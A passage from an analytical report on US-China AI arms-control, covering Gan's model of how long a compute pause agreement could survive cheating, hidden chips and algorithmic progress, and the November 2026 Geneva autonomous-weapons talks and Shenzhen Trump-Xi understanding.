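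If the two countries are equally capable, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If cheating becomes decisive once a country has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of full-speed development, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, the agreement never holds.

This is a problem for Plan A, under which both countries would raise the limit on AI together and give everyone access to the results. By 2035 the United States and China would be much closer to equal than they are in Gan's main example, and the planned pause lasts 60 months. Plan A would need either cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes or slower growth in compute.

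### Which assumptions drive the dates

The dates in Gan's working paper come from an illustrative example. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the final dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says a human checked all of its output. The table changes one assumption at a time.

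| Change to the main example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in an open race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

How long an agreement can hold depends most on the price of monitoring and the growth of compute. The speed of AI development has little effect, which is useful because forecasters disagree about it so much.

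Gan's payoffs also assume less danger than the scenario behind them. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent with a race and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. A race is so dangerous that a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible again, but growing compute ends the agreement at month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

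In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In the main example, though, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's lead would matter only if the follower could use it in the meantime, most plausibly for cyberattacks, since most other weapons take too long to build.

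Gan counts the resources used for monitoring but not the secrets that inspections reveal. Including those secrets would shorten the time an agreement can hold. Repeated renewals could lengthen it, because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Plan A's inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. A government could put those chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity and train a secret military model there. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' estimate that this programme would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

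Gan's model is less reassuring. In its main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, but the follower catches up in a year because it learns so much by diffusion. A hidden programme with 1.5 percent of the leader's compute could do research almost as fast. The two estimates are compatible, since catching a frozen rival is much easier than pulling far ahead of it. But they imply that keeping the leader's methods secret matters as much as the chip count, while Plan A would make research public. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

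Gan's model omits an advantage of Plan A. If auditors control the supply of new chips, a hidden programme can't keep growing with the rest of the industry, so its catch-up time shouldn't shrink as quickly. The catch-up time would still shrink for a country that found a way to misuse its declared data centres, where nearly all the new chips would be.

Better algorithms are harder to control because they let a developer do the same work with fewer chips. If they halved the compute needed for a given model every year, then after six years the hidden 1.5 percent could do as much as 96 percent of the original stock could at the start. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such an agreement becomes impossible once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, which is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

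Some critics want to restrict research as well. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably discover an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on research alongside chip tracking and caps on training. It concedes that the agreement would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information. Research would also be much harder to inspect than data centres, since a few people can develop an idea without many chips.

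Another commenter would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. The restriction would directly address Gan's problem, because the response window shrinks only if research capacity grows. But both countries would give up much of the economic growth that Plan A offers them as a reason to join.

### Who decides that a breach has happened

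Plan A's last resort is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's AI chips if it accepts losing its own. A critique also titled *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. As with deterrence by sabotage, it is also unclear when a country has crossed the line, because a dangerous advance may be visible only to experts who disagree about what it means. A member of the Plan A team replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited better proposals.

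Friedman adds that chips placed within a rival's reach could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He also doubts the claim by Plan A's supporters that the checks could work without trust, because each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

His main objection is that the plan can't satisfy both governments. Sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up would appeal to Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a large American lead as containment. Gan's results make this harder to resolve, because narrowing the gap leaves both sides less time to respond, while a wide gap gives the leader more.

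According to Friedman, Plan A has only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening by its individual authors' estimates, which also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. He would start with smaller steps that governments could reverse, such as notifying each other about large projects, giving inspectors limited access to declared civilian data centres and setting up crisis hotlines.

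## Diplomacy in 2026: Geneva and Shenzhen

In November 2026 governments made two attempts to limit military AI, but neither has limited any weapon yet. On 19 November President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, and one of Trump's ministers said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. On 21 November a conference of 128 states in Geneva gave experts two more years to work on rules for autonomous weapons, but didn't decide whether the rules would be binding.

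### How one state can stop the other 127

The Geneva conference reviews the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or can't be aimed only at soldiers. The treaty's members regulate particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without writing a protocol on them.

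The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a text. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as repeatedly blocking talks on a treaty. Consensus would be difficult even if no state objected regularly. If each state were 99 percent likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, there would be a 28 percent chance that all 128 accepted it.

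The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions aren't binding. In November 2025, its disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it warned of "the risk of an emerging arms race". In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution, which the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

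These votes make a treaty look closer than it is, since most of the 163 states build no such weapons and would give up little. Ukraine, an important exception, relies on drones to hold its front line, yet it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage.

Supporters could in theory get past the first veto, because Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members, currently 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 members ready to negotiate. But members have traditionally adopted protocols by consensus, so the objectors could attend and block a protocol, or stay away and ignore it.

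### What the Geneva conference decided

Governments arrived with very different proposals (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*; EconoTimes, *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026).

| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Open negotiations on a binding agreement |
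| The conference chair | Two years to negotiate a binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate, but leave open whether the result is binding |
| United States | Five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No new restrictions for now |

Reports differ on where the three European powers stand. Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of binding law, while IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating it. A government that wants negotiations to start but won't commit to the result could plausibly appear on either list.

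Russia did the most to slow the conference. On the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end. No other state backed the demand, and delegates met informally for the rest of the week. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that many delegations see the European Union as hypocritical because it speaks strongly about Ukraine but says little about Gaza. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had not negotiated in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise.

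According to Rauf, states at the talks agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They did not use the word "negotiate", and they dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews reports, but any state could veto it.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Since 2023 the experts had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), and now they are to write the instrument itself. All the members accepted the experts' previous report in September 2026, so they can agree on a text that does not commit them to anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, said in AP's *Nations agree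 to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states were "pushing the can down the road".

Leads in the drone war lasted from about three months to almost a year, so Russia and Ukraine could each field several new kinds of drone during the experts' two years of work. The United States had proposed five years, which was longer than the full-scale war had lasted by then.

Even a binding treaty might leave out much of today's military AI. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine would not meet that description because a pilot chooses the target. Neither would the Maven software, which recommends targets to people. Rules based on this draft would therefore not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab.

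### Where China stands

In public, China has been more open to a treaty than the United States or Russia. In October 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that the CCW was the best place to discuss these weapons. At the previous review conference in 2021, China's envoy Li Song opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Antena 3 lists China among the states open to a new protocol in 2026.

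China also has a very narrow definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can teach itself to do more than its makers intended. Few armies would want such a weapon. China's definition would probably allow a drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled. Britain's 2017 definition similarly left Britain with nothing to give up.

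China gives up little by supporting a treaty as long as others are sure to block it. China's statements don't show what it would do if Russia and the United States dropped their objections, and it has kept the right to decide when conditions are "mature". It could show that it is serious by accepting a definition that covers drones the Chinese military wants to buy.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Under that law, an army may attack only military targets. It must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and it must take feasible precautions, such as checking what it is about to hit. A commander who releases a drone that can't tell an army truck from a school bus breaks these rules, even without a treaty on AI.

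The Minab case supports their argument, since United Nations investigators didn't need a new treaty to find grounds for calling the strike a war crime.

Opponents of a treaty also fear that new rules would restrain only the states that obey them. American Secretary of State Marco Rubio recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he wasn't speaking about autonomous weapons. The treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, for example, restrained Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states but not their neighbour Russia, which never joined it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the five states decided they might need the mines and left. In the payoff table, they were in the position of the state that gets 0 because it holds back while its rival races.

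Another argument is that an early ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, calls restrictions "premature". Her claim is less convincing because Russia is reportedly already using drones that choose their own targets.

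The Red Cross replies that existing law depends on a person judging each attack, and that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A soldier can predict a bullet's path much better than how a target-recognition program will behave on an unfamiliar street. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, said that such systems don't understand context as people do and are very likely to misidentify targets. The Red Cross therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

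Rules like these would help most before an attack. Existing law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but an engineer designing a drone can't easily turn that into a specification. A treaty could, for example, allow a drone to search only for military vehicles, within a set area and for a set time. Lawyers could check the design against those limits before the army bought it. The general rules work better for judging an attack afterwards, though Minab was a relatively easy case because people had approved the target. If a weapon had chosen the school by itself, investigators would have had to decide whether the commander who launched it should have foreseen the mistake.

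The argument that rules restrain only those who obey them also applies to the law of war, which the same governments say is sufficient. The argument is more persuasive as a claim about what an army would lose by obeying. Few drones choose their own targets yet, so an army would lose little today by giving up autonomous attack, but that loss will probably grow during the two years that states have given themselves to discuss it.

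### What Trump and Xi agreed

The main account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who discussed it on CNBC the next day. He referred to AI as "SI", the Trump administration's term, short for superintelligence. In the interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in three ways that don't mean the same thing. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described Xi's position differently again, according to Rediff (2026).

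| Who said it | Wording | What it would forbid if taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Any attack that AI starts by itself, even in self-defence |
| Bessent | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large automated attacks, but not a strike by a single drone |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Almost nothing, since people already order major operations |
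| Xi, according to Xinhua | The two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" | Unclear |

Xinhua's sentence describes what Xi told Trump the two countries should do, not something they had agreed, and it doesn't mention military action. Bessent's account may still be accurate. China's defence ministry had said in March that humans must keep control of lethal decisions, so Xi could have agreed without changing China's position. But only an American official has reported that he did, so nobody can hold China to it.

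VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Trump and Xi could have written it down, since they agreed to a text on another subject the same day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" on AI, but the White House did not answer questions about them.

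Neither government has published a definition of "major", a way to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the agreement. The definition matters because a war can consist of many small actions. Hardly any of Ukraine's drone strikes in 2025 would count as a major operation. Two armies could automate all such strikes without breaking the agreement under its loosest reading. That reading could also permit the single shot that starts the imagined fight between border drones.

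Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Rivals can agree on one danger while they compete elsewhere, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences. But the two armed forces are competing partly on speed, and waiting for a person to decide takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can act faster than its enemies. He warned that if leaders don't define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

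American delegates in Geneva mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but they still would not commit to a binding treaty.

A separate arrangement may prove more useful. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had earlier worked on a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI-related threats. If the two countries extended it to military accidents, a government whose drone had fired by mistake would at least know whom to contact.

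### Two earlier promises

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was narrower and much clearer than the one Bessent described, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is and only a few people in each country can order its use. Both governments also published the promise in nearly the same words, so either could later quote the other's account.

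The two countries did not agree on any inspections. A promise about launch decisions would be very hard to check anyway, because inspectors would have to examine each country's most secret command systems. Nuclear powers also seem more willing to make such promises on their own than under pressure from others. According to the UN, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 118 to 9 in 2025 for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among those against.

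The other promise came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's statement, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed that declaration, which was not legally binding.

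Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back compared with their adversaries. This describes the problem of a binding limit well, but it doesn't explain why a state would refuse to sign a non-binding declaration, since a state that planned to race could sign and race anyway. The United States and China may have had other objections. Trump, for example, has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Or they may have thought that breaking even a non-binding promise would do them some harm.

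### What breaking a promise would cost

None of the four texts includes a penalty, so a violator would pay only if others found out and reacted.

| Text | What states promised | Likely cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Criticism, and a greater risk of accidental nuclear war |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Principles for responsible use | Embarrassment for the states that signed |
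| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent | An accusation that the violator could deny |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Two years of work on an instrument | None, since there is no rule to break yet |

The payoff table gives an idea of how large the cost would have to be. If its rival holds back, a state that races does better by 2 − *h*, where *h* is the expected harm from its own programme. Suppose others expose a violation with probability *p* and the violator then loses *c* in reputation, trade or goodwill. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

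*p* × *c* ≥ 2 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5 and others would notice one violation in ten, *c* has to be at least 15, or three times the table's highest payoff. Bad publicity is unlikely to cause a loss that large. If *h* is 1.9, a *c* of 1 is enough, and if *h* is 2 or more, the state needs no penalty.

The nuclear promise is probably in the last group. A government that let software launch its missiles would endanger its own cities, so it has a strong reason to keep people in charge even if it can't check whether its rival does. The promise may therefore have barely changed what either country does. It can still reassure each government that the other sees the danger the same way, which matters if each would hold back only when it expects the other to. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might choose differently, as the Soviet Union did when it partly automated retaliation.

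Ordinary attack drones are a harder case because *h* is smaller and violations are easier to hide. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, suggest that a norm in such a case can make weapons less attractive to produce in peacetime but may not hold once a war makes them useful. Governments tired of the CCW's consensus rule went outside the CCW to write a ban on cluster munitions, which they adopted in 2008. The United States never joined, yet the last American company making the weapons stopped in 2016, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. But the United States still had large stocks, and in 2023 it sent some to Ukraine, where shells were running short.

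Rauf says treaty supporters are increasingly willing to take the same route with autonomous weapons if the CCW stays blocked. No state could veto such a treaty, and its rules could be strong, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out. It might still influence them through allies that refused to host or buy banned weapons. That influence would be weaker than it was for cluster munitions, because the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software. Its manufacturer can always say it sells the legal version.

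States can also enforce a promise on themselves by writing it into national law, which an army's own lawyers and courts can apply whether or not a rival is watching. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI, but neither has passed. Such a law could outlast the president who made the promise in Shenzhen. But Washington would have little reason to believe that a similar Chinese law restrained the Chinese military, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.
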